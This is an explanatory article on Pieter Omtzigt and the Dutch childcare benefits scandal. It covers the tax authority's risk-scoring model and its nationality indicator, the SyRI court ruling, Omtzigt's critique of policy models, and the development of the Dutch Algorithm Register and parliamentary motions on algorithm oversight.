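# Pieter Omtzigt and Dutch oversight of government algorithms after the childcare benefits scandal

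## The benefits scandal and the SyRI ruling, to 2020

Pieter Omtzigt (born 1974) is a Dutch economist who sat in the House of Representatives, the lower house of parliament, from 2003 to May 2025 with two short breaks. He wrote his doctorate on cointegration, a technique in time-series statistics, and as a politician he worked mostly on taxes and pensions. He belonged to the Christian Democratic Appeal (CDA) until 2021, then sat as an independent, and founded the party New Social Contract in 2023. He is best known for helping to expose the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated about 26,000 parents as fraudsters between roughly 2005 and 2019. Officials selected some of those parents with a model that scored benefit applications for risk, and the affair has become a standard example in debates about government algorithms. The model's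 share of the damage is less clear than that reputation suggests.

### How a benefit turned into a debt

Dutch parents buy childcare themselves and the state refunds part of the cost, from 33.3% for high-income households up to 96% for low-income ones. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) investigated the scheme. Its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, is the most detailed account of how the tax authority's benefits division checked the roughly 583,000 households receiving the benefit. The division pays before it has checked anything and settles the final amount afterwards, so parents can owe money back without having done anything wrong.

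Paying first and checking later also makes abuse easier. From 2011 politicians wanted more done about fraud, and more urgently after journalists revealed in 2013 that a gang had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register briefly and collect benefits. The division had to show that the money it reclaimed covered the cost of its new methods. Amnesty International's study of the scandal, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), calls this a perverse incentive to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusation was right.

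Officials selected a parent's file for review either because the model had given it a high score or because someone had sent in a tip about the childminding agency. The division then held back payments and asked for documents. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. The division could reclaim everything it had paid and stop future payments because of a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution. Amnesty reports that if a parent whom officials had marked as a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the division added the label "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without looking into the case. Parents with that label could not repay in instalments.

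Appeals failed for years because the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, held that the law required full repayment. The 2005 act on income-dependent benefits had no hardship clause. The Council did not reverse itself until October 2019, when it ruled that the tax authority could weigh whether a repayment demand was proportionate. Parliament had noticed part of the problem by November 2010, when the House passed a nonbinding motion asking the government to recover money from fraudulent childminding agencies and spare parents who had acted in good faith. The minister, Henk Kamp, replied that the law did not allow this and that parents should take their agency to court.

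### The risk classification model

The benefits division began using its risk classification model in 2013. The division's director said it was meant to catch errors while the benefit was still an advance, so that parents would not face large repayments after the year ended.

Staff trained the model on past applications, some correct and some incorrect, and kept adding new examples. The resulting scorecard listed several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare location, with points for each possible value. The model added up the points for each new application or change to an existing one and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled earlier incorrect ones, the higher it scored. Low-scoring applications went through automatically. Each month, staff manually checked the 100 highest-scoring applications, although the division also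 stated that staff in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then worked down from there. The official who opened the file could not see which indicators had raised the score.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. On the May 2018 scorecard, one value of this variable added 8 points and the other subtracted 1. A missing or unknown value also added 8. The director testified that not being Dutch raised the risk, so the 8 points presumably went to non-Dutch applicants. She also said that nationality alone could never produce a high score. The tax authority said the indicator dated from 2013, but the AP could confirm it only from March 2016 because nobody had documented the model's earlier training. The indicator was dropped in October 2018 because it no longer predicted anything when the model was retrained.

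The AP concluded that the indicator was unlawful, because a less intrusive use of the data would have sufficed, and discriminatory, because the distinction had no objective justification. It found that the division had committed two further violations by keeping and using the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which it did not need, and by using nationality to look for organised fraud. The state secretary for finance endorsed these conclusions, as she recalled in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to the House. The AP later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, the trade publication Computable reported.

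Amnesty went further and called the practice racial profiling, arguing that nationality is one element of ethnicity. The government objected that a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship does not make nationality a risk factor. This defence is weak because a model that scores people by whether they are Dutch is scoring them by nationality. But Amnesty relied largely on the AP's investigation for how the model worked, so the two reports are not independent evidence on that point.

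### Tips, group investigations and the FSV list

The model calculated scores for applications, but it is often confused with FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*), the tax authority's internal list of people suspected of fraud.

A team called CAF, set up in 2013 to find the organisers behind benefit fraud, ran the group investigations. It believed these organisers were often childcare businesses. Cases began with a tip from the police, a municipal health service or another part of the tax authority, for example about a childminder's implausible timesheets or a string of logins under different citizen numbers from one internet address. Staff then pulled data on every parent involved, including first and second nationality, and summarised it in an internal memo. They sometimes added the model's risk scores as background, but the tax authority told the AP that the scores did not determine which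 cases the team took up.

Some of the crudest uses of nationality were in this work. One 2014 case began with incorrect tax deductions for gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people, filed from an internet address belonging to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The benefits division then requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit, 6,047 of them for childcare. The AP could not establish why a signal about at most 150 people had led to such a large search. The division itself wrote in a memo that a link with the neighbourhood was more plausible than one with nationality. In CAF 11, the case that eventually exposed the scandal, officials classified 317 clients of a single childminding agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters. Almost all had dual nationality.

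### What the model did and what the law did

An invented case helps to separate the causes. A mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. She is entitled to 90%, so she receives €10,800 in advances and must pay the remaining €1,200 herself. One month she is short of money, and over the year she pays only €1,000 of her share.

In the autumn she reports extra hours of childcare. The model scores the change, and her file ranks among the month's top 100, partly because she is not Dutch. An official holds back the new payment and asks for her contract and bank statements. So far the model has caused a delay, some paperwork and a greater chance of scrutiny than a Dutch neighbour would have had.

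The official then notices the missing €200. Under a proportionate rule, she would keep 90% of the €11,800 she paid, or €10,620, and repay €180. Under the law as the tax authority and the courts then read it, she loses her entitlement for the whole year and owes €10,800, sixty times as much. If the official also marks her as a fraudster, she cannot pay in instalments, because her debt is well over €3,000. None of this depends on her risk score, so a Dutch neighbour with the same €200 gap, whose file an official opened after a tip, would owe the same.

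### How far this was an algorithm scandal

The best argument for putting the model at the centre of the scandal is that a ruinous rule harms only the people who are checked. The model ranked thousands of applications for checking, and for years it placed non-Dutch parents higher on the list. It gave no reasons for its scores, so officials could hardly explain their suspicion to a parent who asked. It also learned from applications that the authority had earlier judged incorrect, so any bias in those judgements could reappear in the scores. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, describes an anti-fraud policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm". In *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the press release for its study, Amnesty International presents the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents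 as a result of the system. DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry found that algorithms played a key part.

Amnesty's study is more cautious than its press release. In the study, Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and declines to attribute all the harm to it. The dates also count against the press release's stronger claim. In *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek*, his written statement as a former head of the tax authority, Uijlenbroek (2020) placed many parents' troubles between 2010 and 2015, but the model started only in 2013. He had an interest in how the scandal was explained, but the 2010 motion confirms that parents were already facing these demands.

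If the model sent staff 100 applications a month from the start of 2013 to the end of 2019, it sent 8,400 in all, about a third of the number of wronged parents, and not every check ended in an accusation. The rule about scores above 0.8 may have increased that total, but the model still seems unlikely to have selected most of the 26,000 parents.

Bouwmeester compares the affair with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched welfare records against tax returns and raised debts automatically, wrongly in about 470,000 cases. The two are alike in their harshness and in the failure of parliament and the courts to stop them, which is his main subject. They are less alike in their technology, because the Dutch model never calculated a debt or declared anyone a fraudster. He also writes that the algorithm disproportionately targeted minorities with a second nationality, but the AP, which had the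 scorecards, found that the model treated dual nationals as Dutch. Second nationality was used in the group investigations, where people typed the queries.

On this evidence, the model was partly but not mainly to blame. It made the checks discriminatory and opaque, but families went bankrupt because officials demanded all-or-nothing repayment and judges upheld it.

### How the scandal came out

Officials disclosed little. When the Dutch data protection regulator (AP) asked in July 2017, the tax authority said it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not select people for checks by nationality. In April 2019 the director of the benefits division admitted that this answer was partly wrong and partly incomplete. An in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, had warned in 2017 that the division was acting wrongly in the CAF 11 case, but her memo became public only in October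 2020.

The National Ombudsman described the treatment of 232 of the Eindhoven families as disproportionately harsh in August 2017, to little effect. RTL Nieuws, a broadcaster, and the newspaper Trouw brought the story to a wide public in September 2018. Their joint reporting also revealed that the AP was looking into possible ethnic profiling, as Computable noted at the time. In parliament, Renske Leijten and Omtzigt did most of the work on the scandal. They took up the parents' cases and kept demanding answers and documents from the government. Leijten's Socialist Party, then in opposition, opened a hotline for parents and in August 2019 gave the government a "black book" drawn from 280 complaints. Omtzigt's CDA was in the governing coalition, so he was pressing ministers whom his own party kept in office.

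In July 2020 the House set up a committee to question ministers and officials under oath. *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (Van Dam, 2020), the chairman's speech presenting the report, listed eight members, including Leijten but not Omtzigt, so the findings are not his. The committee presented its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"; Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020), on 17 December 2020, without having seen a closed archive of tax authority files that surfaced later. Two state secretaries summarized the report for the House in *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Tweede Kamer, 2020), writing that many parents never stood a chance and that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed lawmakers and the judiciary as well as the tax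 authority, and Omtzigt's own diagnosis would be similarly broad. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

### The SyRI judgment

Ten months before that report, a court had struck down the legal basis of another anti-fraud system, the Ministry of Social Affairs' SyRI (System Risk Indication). Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies could jointly ask the minister to link their files and look for signs of welfare fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. A processing agency replaced names and citizen numbers with codes, ran the combined data through a risk model, and decoded the records that scored above a threshold. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate then decided who merited a "risk report", a finding that a person or company was worth investigating. The report could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person concerned.

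The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, debts, benefits, pensions, education, fines, civic integration and health insurance. In its judgment of 5 February 2020, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, The Hague District Court remarked that it was hard to imagine personal data that did not qualify.

The Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists brought the case with privacy and civil rights groups, an association of psychotherapy practices, a national council of benefit clients and two writers. The trade union federation FNV joined them. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, filed a brief that warned of the threat to the rights of the poorest, according to the American Society of International Law.

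Their case rested mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need, but found the law disproportionate because it lacked safeguards. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that citizens would otherwise adjust their behaviour. The judges therefore could not verify the state's assurance that SyRI was a simple decision tree, and people in the files could not defend themselves against a report. No one could check for bias either, which was a serious problem because the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The judges also objected that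 each participating body assessed for itself whether its data were needed, with no independent review of a project as a whole. They declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect.

The SyRI ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. The court objected to this particular law because it allowed the use of a great deal of data and very little of that use could be checked. It agreed with the state that government should use new technology against fraud, and it held that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8.

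The claimants also argued that a SyRI risk report was an automated decision because no human was meaningfully involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only under certain exceptions and with safeguards. The judges agreed that a report significantly affected the person's private life, but they did not rule on whether it was automated decision-making, because the SyRI legislation already failed under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The benefits division's model raised the same question, because an official made the decision, but only about files the model had picked, and without knowing why it had picked them.

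## What Omtzigt said was wrong and what he proposed, 2021 to 2023

The judges in the SyRI case objected to a risk model that nobody outside the government could inspect. Omtzigt made a similar complaint about a different kind of model a year later, in February 2021, when he published a book and gave two lectures on what was wrong with the Dutch state. The cabinet had resigned weeks earlier. The models he attacked were mostly economic ones, which ministries and political parties use to forecast things like purchasing power, employment and car sales rather than to score individual people.

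The book *Een nieuw sociaal contract* (Omtzigt, 2021) has one part on models and another on the benefits scandal. The lecture *Modellen regeren Den Haag* (Omtzigt, 2021), or "Models rule The Hague", is entirely about policy models. The next day, at the Amsterdam debating centre De Balie, he gave *Tien voorstellen voor meer macht- en tegenmacht in Nederland* (Omtzigt, 2021), a lecture with ten proposals for stronger checks on power. It covers the scandal, blacklists, courts and withheld documents. Neither lecture mentions algorithms, so readers have to infer his view of risk scoring in this period from his argument about economic models, and only part of that argument applies.

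### What a model leaves out

Omtzigt had written his doctorate partly on how to select statistical models, and he did not want to abolish them. In the book he calls them a useful aid, valid only as long as their assumptions hold. He criticizes politicians for picking whichever policy scores best in the model, even when they know the model is wrong.

His main example is the purchasing-power table. The social affairs ministry or the CPB, the government's economic forecasting bureau, calculates how a plan affects the incomes of a few standard households, such as a single mother or a couple on typical wages. Newspapers lead with the results, so governments design measures that look good in the table. Early this century, Omtzigt said, the government raised a tax deduction for pensioners instead of simply raising the state pension. Every pensioner was entitled to the deduction, so the table showed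 them all gaining. Only a quarter claimed it, so the improvement cost a quarter as much as a real one, and those who missed out generally had the smallest private pensions.

He applied the same reasoning to childcare benefit. In a purchasing-power model, €900 a month paid as an advance is worth the same as €900 paid as a fixed subsidy. For a parent the two are very different, because the tax authority can demand an advance back. This is the closest link he drew between models and the scandal. It helps explain why policymakers overlooked the risk they were placing on families, but not why officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall or why judges allowed it.

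Omtzigt thought the employment forecasts had a harsher effect. In the CPB's models, people work more when work pays better, so a party can "create jobs" in the forecasts by cutting the income of people without work. He said such incentives can turn into instruments of torture. Someone who is partly disabled and cannot find a job, for example, then lives on a few hundred euros a month.

### Who can check it

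The electric-car model is his best example of secrecy. The government used it to predict how many people would buy electric and hybrid cars if they received tax breaks. Many of its 5,200 variables, which include future battery prices and the price of petrol cars, are very uncertain. In 2012 the government used the model to estimate that the tax breaks would cost €215 million a year in 2015 and 2016, but they cost nearly four times as much. Ministers and the environmental planning bureau still kept using the model, which the government did not own and which was partly secret. Omtzigt said that anyone who criticised it was treated as an opponent of electric driving.

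Omtzigt wanted the government and its planning bureaus to commit to the standard of the natural sciences, where others must be able to reproduce a result. For models, that means publishing them so that outsiders can test and criticise them.

Publication would have let an outside economist rerun the calculation with more buyers responding to the tax break and show parliament how quickly the cost grew, though it would not by itself have made the forecast right. At De Balie, Omtzigt recalled that the public health institute had at first assumed that Covid patients would spend ten days in intensive care, when the real figure was 23, which meant 130% more beds. He called the mistake normal and objected only that models contain far more uncertainty than the authorities admit.

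Much of this also applies to the risk classification model. Anyone who had the scorecard could have seen that not being Dutch added points. But in the SyRI case, the state argued for secrecy on the grounds that people would adjust their behaviour. That argument does not apply to a car forecast, and Omtzigt did not address it in either lecture. One answer would be to show the full model to judges and regulators but publish only part of it.

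Omtzigt was less strict in practice than in his lectures. In August 2024, when his party was in government, he bargained late into the night with the other coalition parties over purchasing-power figures from the kind of model he had criticised.

### Documents, judges and inspectors

Most of the De Balie lecture is about people who should have stopped the tax authority and did not. Omtzigt said he had put 500 to 600 questions to the government since 2017, and that with other members' questions the total was probably around 2,000. The House still did not get the papers that mattered, including a 2009 opinion in which the state's own lawyer doubted the tax authority's reading of the law, and Sandra Palmen's 2017 memo. Article 68 of the constitution obliges ministers to inform parliament. Omtzigt said the government had reinterpreted it so that members could get information about a document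 but not the document itself. He compared this to asking an accountant to approve the books based on the boss's description of the receipts.

Several of his ten proposals follow from that experience. He wanted proper archives and compliance with Article 68. He wanted inspectorates to have their own budgets and a duty to publish, since many answered to the minister whose services they inspected. He thought the House should go through bills article by article, because members who all favour fighting fraud can easily miss a badly drafted penalty clause. He also wanted better protection for officials who report wrongdoing, and the name of someone able to fix a problem with the decision in every government letter. Finally, he called for fewer planning bureaus, "far fewer models" and more people in think tanks.

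Omtzigt's most ambitious proposal was a constitutional court. Dutch judges may not test acts of parliament against the constitution, and he expected that changing this would take five to ten years. The court would protect citizens, and a member of parliament could ask it to order the release of a document.

The proposed constitutional court is less convincing as a remedy for the scandal itself, because judges had failed to use the powers they had. Dutch judges can already test laws against human rights treaties, which is how the district court in The Hague stopped SyRI. The Council of State also changed its position on repayments in 2019 without any new powers. The argument for new powers is stronger for access to documents, because members of parliament had little beyond persistence to help them get it.

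By August 2023, when he was founding his own party, Omtzigt had turned several of these ideas into detailed proposals, collected in the party's 40-page starting document, *Politieke lijn Groep Omtzigt* (Nieuw Sociaal Contract, 2023). Its demand about models is narrower than his earlier one. It calls for less decision-making based on models that are not public, and for transparent assumptions behind the models that remain. The party wanted to write the Article 68 duty into an ordinary law, with effective penalties for ministers, and to let the inspectorate for government records impose fines. It also reported that, after a motion by Omtzigt, the government was working on a rule allowing citizens to correct mistakes during administrative proceedings, as the government already could. That modest change might have helped a parent who had lost a year's benefit over a missing signature more than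 a constitutional court would have.

### The Venice Commission

Omtzigt wanted outside advice on the courts first. He said a member of parliament should be slow to interfere with how judges work. He told the audience at De Balie that the House was voting at that moment on whether to ask the Venice Commission to examine the Dutch system. The commission is a body of constitutional experts that advises members of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. His party's document credits him with initiating the opinion that followed in 2021.

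According to Nieuw Sociaal Contract, the commission recommended giving a sizeable minority in parliament the right to investigate. In the Netherlands the governing majority can block a hearing or an inquiry. Omtzigt proposed a threshold of 50 of the 150 members. He had won a small part of this by 2023, when 50 members could summon the head of an inspectorate. A minority right to investigate would have been useful in the benefits scandal, because the governing parties, including his own, had reason to avoid embarrassing their ministers.

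He also had a part in a later request, when a Council of Europe committee he sat on asked the Venice Commission in 2023 about the Dutch law on the organisation of the courts.

### Personal data and algorithms

In 2021 Omtzigt's main concern about data was blacklists. He told the De Balie audience that once officials had marked someone as a fraudster, the label spread to every government system and could cost that person a rented home or a job. He gave no evidence that it spread so far. His other point was more solid. The tax authority's records were so disordered that it could not tell citizens what data it held on them, and it would not comply with the GDPR until after 2024.

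The chapter on public administration in the 2023 document has one paragraph on this subject. It says authorities share personal data too easily, without a good reason or a clear purpose, and gives the FSV list as an example. The chapter does not mention algorithms.

Omtzigt discussed algorithms and AI on 6 September 2023, in the Binnenhof lecture at the press centre in The Hague. Aalberts (2023), in *De rechtsstaat is oersaai, hoe vaak Pieter Omtzigt er ook over begint*, described the lecture's theme as the relation between citizens and the state. Citizens should control the government in a democracy, whereas the government controls them in a dictatorship. Pascal, in *If the government itself does not comply with the laws*, published a ChatGPT summary of the text, which is a weak source for Omtzigt's exact words. In that summary, Omtzigt argued that the dangers of algorithms and AI begin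 before anyone switches on the technology, with a government that breaks data protection law and hides what it does. This fits his statements since 2021, which treated algorithms as one more tool of a badly supervised state.

Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) quoted Omtzigt warning that safeguards against the next failure were too weak. The headline blames algorithms, but the article opens with Chermaine Leysner, a mother of three who received a demand for more than €100,000 in 2012, the year before the risk classification model came into use. Her case therefore supports Omtzigt's diagnosis better than the headline.

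### The bill on pooling data

While Omtzigt was criticising blacklists, parliament was considering a law that would let authorities share much more data. The bill on data processing by partnerships (Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden, WGS) gives a legal basis to partnerships in which public bodies, sometimes with private ones such as banks, combine their data on citizens. In the House debate recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Reactie op nadere adviezen Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, the liberal party D66 called it "super-SyRI", because it legitimises linking databases and analysing them automatically. The bill does improve on SyRI in one respect, by requiring partnerships to tell people that they are exchanging their data, although Computable notes that there are exceptions.

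The House voted on amendments to the bill on 17 December 2020, the day the parliamentary committee presented its report on the scandal. The Senate's overview of the votes, Eerste Kamer (2020), lists the CDA in favour of letting the partnerships share information with one another, for example when criminal relatives live with children in youth care. The overview gives the votes by party, so it doesn't show what Omtzigt himself thought. Ten weeks later, at De Balie, he attacked blacklists without mentioning the bill.

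After Omtzigt left the CDA, his votes can be distinguished from the party's. In April 2023 D66 proposed a motion that parliament should see any government order creating a new partnership before it took effect. The motion failed in the House on 9 May, with Omtzigt in favour and the CDA against, according to Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Reactie op nadere adviezen Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2023). A year later the House did secure a role for itself through an amending bill. Both the CDA and New Social Contract voted for it, according to Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Waarborgen van parlementaire betrokkenheid bij de aanwijzing van samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024). Explaining New Social Contract's vote, Omtzigt's party colleague Six Dijkstra spoke of safeguarding fundamental rights. The Senate passed the WGS that month with the support of the CDA and D66, after the justice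 minister had resolved D66's doubts.

The 2023 vote is consistent with Omtzigt's argument about parliamentary control, but it is little evidence of whether he thought the state should pool so much data. He did not oppose data sharing in principle. In the ChatGPT summary of the Binnenhof lecture, he complains that privacy rules slowed the freezing of Russian assets and kept officials from reaching children taken from their homes in the benefits scandal.

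### Choosing whom to check

The practical case for risk selection is that an agency cannot check everyone. The benefits division paid about 583,000 households, and checking each once at 100 files a month would take nearly 500 years. If five in every 100 applications contain an error, an official who checks 100 at random will find about five. If 30 of the 100 applications that a model ranks as riskiest contain errors, she will find 30 for the same work, and those parents will learn of the mistake before their debt has grown.

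That argument holds only if the model works and someone checks that it does. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) concluded that responsible use was possible, but only three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six had problems ranging from poor control over performance to possible bias and data leaks. An agency also needs to check some files at random, because staff who open only the files the model selects never find out what it misses.

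Omtzigt mostly proposed openness and stronger supervision as the remedy for bad models. Amnesty International, by contrast, called for a ban on racist algorithms, and its study of the scandal criticised the Netherlands for having no ban on racial profiling. Disclosure would have revealed the benefits division's nationality indicator, but someone would still have had to notice it and challenge it successfully. A ban on using nationality would have made the indicator illegal from the start, whether or not it helped to find errors.

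Bans also have a weakness, because other data can stand in for the forbidden kind. The division dropped the nationality indicator in 2018 when it no longer improved the model's predictions. Nationality may have stopped being related to errors, or the remaining indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare, may already have picked out many of the same parents. To find out which, someone would have needed the nationality data to compare the scores of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants whose applications were correct.

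## The Algorithm Register and the algorithm supervisor, 2021 to 2026

After the benefits scandal, parliament backed a motion that led to the Algorithm Register, the public website on which Dutch government bodies describe algorithms they use. Jesse Klaver, leader of the green-left party GroenLinks, and seven other members tabled it on 19 January 2021, four days after the cabinet resigned. Omtzigt did not sign it. *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s* (Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues, 2021) asked the government to remove nationality, ethnicity and place of birth from all its risk models and blacklists. The signatories warned that this would not be enough, because a profile built from postcodes or IP addresses can discriminate too, so they also asked the government to publish which algorithms it uses, for what purpose and on which datasets.

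The House adopted it. The cabinet agreed to a register but did not carry out the ban in full, and it continued to allow data on origin where there was an objective justification. In October 2021, *Motie van het lid Dassen c.s.* (Dassen, 2021) called for registration to be mandatory for public bodies, and the House supported that as well.

The site went online on 21 December 2022, and the interior ministry announced it that day in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022). The ministry gives all such letters to the House the same title, so they can only be distinguished by date. The letter of 9 September 2025 (Ministerie van BZK, 2025) puts the launch in early 2022. This must be a mistake, since the letter of 18 December 2025 (Ministerie van BZK, 2025) again gives December 2022.

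### What an entry tells a citizen

The register's guidance sorts algorithms into four categories. Category A is for high-risk AI systems, the most strictly regulated class that the EU's AI Act permits. Category B is for impactful algorithms, which have direct legal effects on people or affect how the government classifies them. Agencies put an algorithm in category C if they have another reason to publish it, and in category D if an exception applies, for example to protect criminal investigations. Each agency classifies its own algorithms and writes its own entries.

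An entry has fields for the algorithm's purpose, its legal basis, the role people play in decisions, the risks and any impact assessment. Under risks, the agency should explain whether and how it checked for discrimination.

The benefits division's risk classification model illustrates how much this would help. Suppose the division had registered it in early 2018. A parent would have read that the model looks for errors before an advance turns into a large debt, and that an official makes the decision. Both statements would have been true. But she might not have learned that non-Dutch applicants got 8 extra points, because agencies may leave out indicators that fraudsters could exploit (Ministerie van BZK, 2025, letter of 14 November). That exception should not have applied, since people can't easily change their nationality to get a lower score, but the division itself would have decided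 whether it did. Under "risks" in the register entry, the division might well have repeated its 2017 assurance to the AP that it did not select people by nationality.

The entry also would not have told her whether the model had picked her file. In March 2025 the House unanimously asked the government to tell citizens whenever automated risk selection had led to a decision about them. The state secretary, Eddie van Marum, replied in the November letter that a decision must mention risk selection if it prompted the check. He gave priority to checks for fraud and other irregularities. Explaining to each person why the system had selected them would mean changing software, letters and working methods, and he could not say whether that was feasible. People whom officials check and then clear may hear nothing, because no decision follows.

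### How full the register is

In February 2023 the GroenLinks member Bouchallikh complained that central government had registered fewer than 30 algorithms, although the Court of Audit knew of at least 86 (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023). The following month Stephan van Baarle of the party DENK cited a figure of 28, and a member of the liberal VVD objected that the website showed 109. Both numbers could be right, because the lower one appears to cover only central government, while the website also includes municipalities and other bodies.

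The register then grew from 675 entries on 1 January 2025 to about 1,000 in September. On 18 December 2025 it held 1,214 entries from 300 organisations. Of the entries, 31 were high-risk AI systems, 572 were impactful algorithms and the other 611 were in category C. Another 200 organisations had an account but had published nothing, some perhaps because they had nothing to publish.

Nobody has a complete list of the algorithms that the government uses, so these totals do not show what is missing from the register. The Court of Audit came closest to one for AI in October 2024, when it counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only 5% of them in the register. It also reported that agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

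The finance ministry has published more detailed figures for the agencies involved in the benefits scandal. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Minister en de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025) gives the position in June 2025:

| Organisation | Category A | Category B | Category C | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax authority | 0 | 84 | not given | 35 |
| Customs | 0 | 48 | not given | 48 |
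| Benefits authority | 0 | 26 | 20 | 5 |
| Ministry's policy department | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

The tax authority had dealt with 39 of its 84 algorithms, but merged some of them into a single entry. Customs had finished. The benefits authority, now separate from the tax authority, was furthest behind, which it blamed on new algorithms and a shortage of staff. It planned to publish 11 of its category B algorithms in 2025 and the rest in 2026. Sandra Palmen, the lawyer who had warned about the CAF 11 case, signed the letter as a state secretary.

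The interior ministry has asked the government's internal audit service to examine how accurate and complete the register's entries are, because having more entries does not necessarily mean they are good. The ministry expected the results in the second quarter of 2026.

### Motions and Omtzigt's votes

Members of parliament had been impatient from the start. Van Baarle and Barbara Kathmann of the Labour Party asked the government, in *Motie van de leden Van Baarle en Kathmann* (2023), to make public bodies register all high-risk algorithms by the end of 2023, whatever the AI Act turned out to require. The state secretary for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, advised against the motion in the debate of 28 March, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*. She still had to decide exactly what belonged in the register and preferred to rely on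 agencies' cooperation for the time being. Van Baarle said he was sick of non-binding guidance.

In *Motie van het lid Leijten* (2023), Renske Leijten, who had worked with Omtzigt on the benefits scandal, asked the government to abolish the exemption for law enforcement. Van Huffelen objected that people could misuse the information. Leijten then amended the motion so that the authorities could still withhold an algorithm to protect an investigation, but would have to give reasons and let the supervisor inspect it.

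On 4 April 2023, the House adopted Leijten's amended motion and rejected the duty to register. It also rejected her request to equip the AP to supervise how algorithms work, how agencies use them and what they contain. Three more proposals from Van Baarle and Kathmann failed: a Dutch definition of high-risk algorithms, model contracts with safeguards against discrimination, and compulsory safeguards in the government's guidance. The House passed a motion by Kathmann and others asking the government to study whether teams of experts with confidential access to the whole algorithm could help fight discrimination.

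Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* lists Omtzigt by name as an independent and shows that he voted for all seven of these motions. The CDA supported only the one on expert teams. Omtzigt didn't speak in the debate or put his name to any of the motions, so the record doesn't show his reasons. His vote for Leijten's amended motion is the most informative, because that motion offered an answer to the argument for secrecy, which he had not addressed in his 2021 lectures.

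In 2023 the House adopted a motion for a narrower duty, Computable reported. The motion, by Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66, required central government to register new high-risk algorithms and carry out a human rights assessment of them. The first question in the assessment (known by its Dutch initials, IAMA) is whether an algorithm is needed at all. Parliament had already called for such assessments to be compulsory, but in February 2023 Bouchallikh said that nobody had yet completed one.

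By 2025 members of parliament were pressing for impactful algorithms to be registered too. In *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra* (2025), Omtzigt's party colleague Six Dijkstra asked every ministry for a plan to register them, followed by a progress letter that would also cover the legal requirements for risk selection. Only the CDA voted against the motion, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2025). This time the record lists votes by party and does not name Omtzigt.

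In May 2025, Van Nispen complained in *Motie van het lid Van Nispen* (2025) that the government had still not done what the House had asked, and demanded that it publish every algorithm that might use risk profiling. He argued that without documentation, outsiders could not tell whether an official had really made a decision. Van Marum later cited the motion as a request from the House, which implies that it passed.

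### Why there is still no legal duty

When the register launched in December 2022, the government was preparing to make registration mandatory, starting in 2024 at the earliest. In September 2025 Van Marum decided against a mandate for the time being. He wrote that the register was growing and that ministries had promised to include all their high-risk AI systems by the end of the year. He preferred to turn the government's guidance on algorithms into standards that an independent IT auditor could check. The leaders of a public body would then answer to its elected council for the auditor's findings, and supervisors could build on that.

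His letter also contains a good argument for a legal duty to register algorithms. He wrote that complete and accurate registration depends on solid supervision. But a supervisor has little to enforce if an agency leaves out an entry that the law doesn't require. The benefits authority's five entries suggest that registration can suffer when it has to compete with other work. The law would need careful drafting, because an agency could comply with a vague description and parliament would have to define which algorithms the duty covered. Van Marum's audits could help to enforce it.

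Ministers had also counted on the AI Act, which will require high-risk AI systems to be registered in an EU database. Organisations will also have to tell people when they use such a system to make or help make decisions about them. These duties apply to category A, which had only 31 of the 1,214 entries in December 2025. The tax authority, customs and the benefits authority all reported no such systems, so by their own classification the Act would not require them to register anything.

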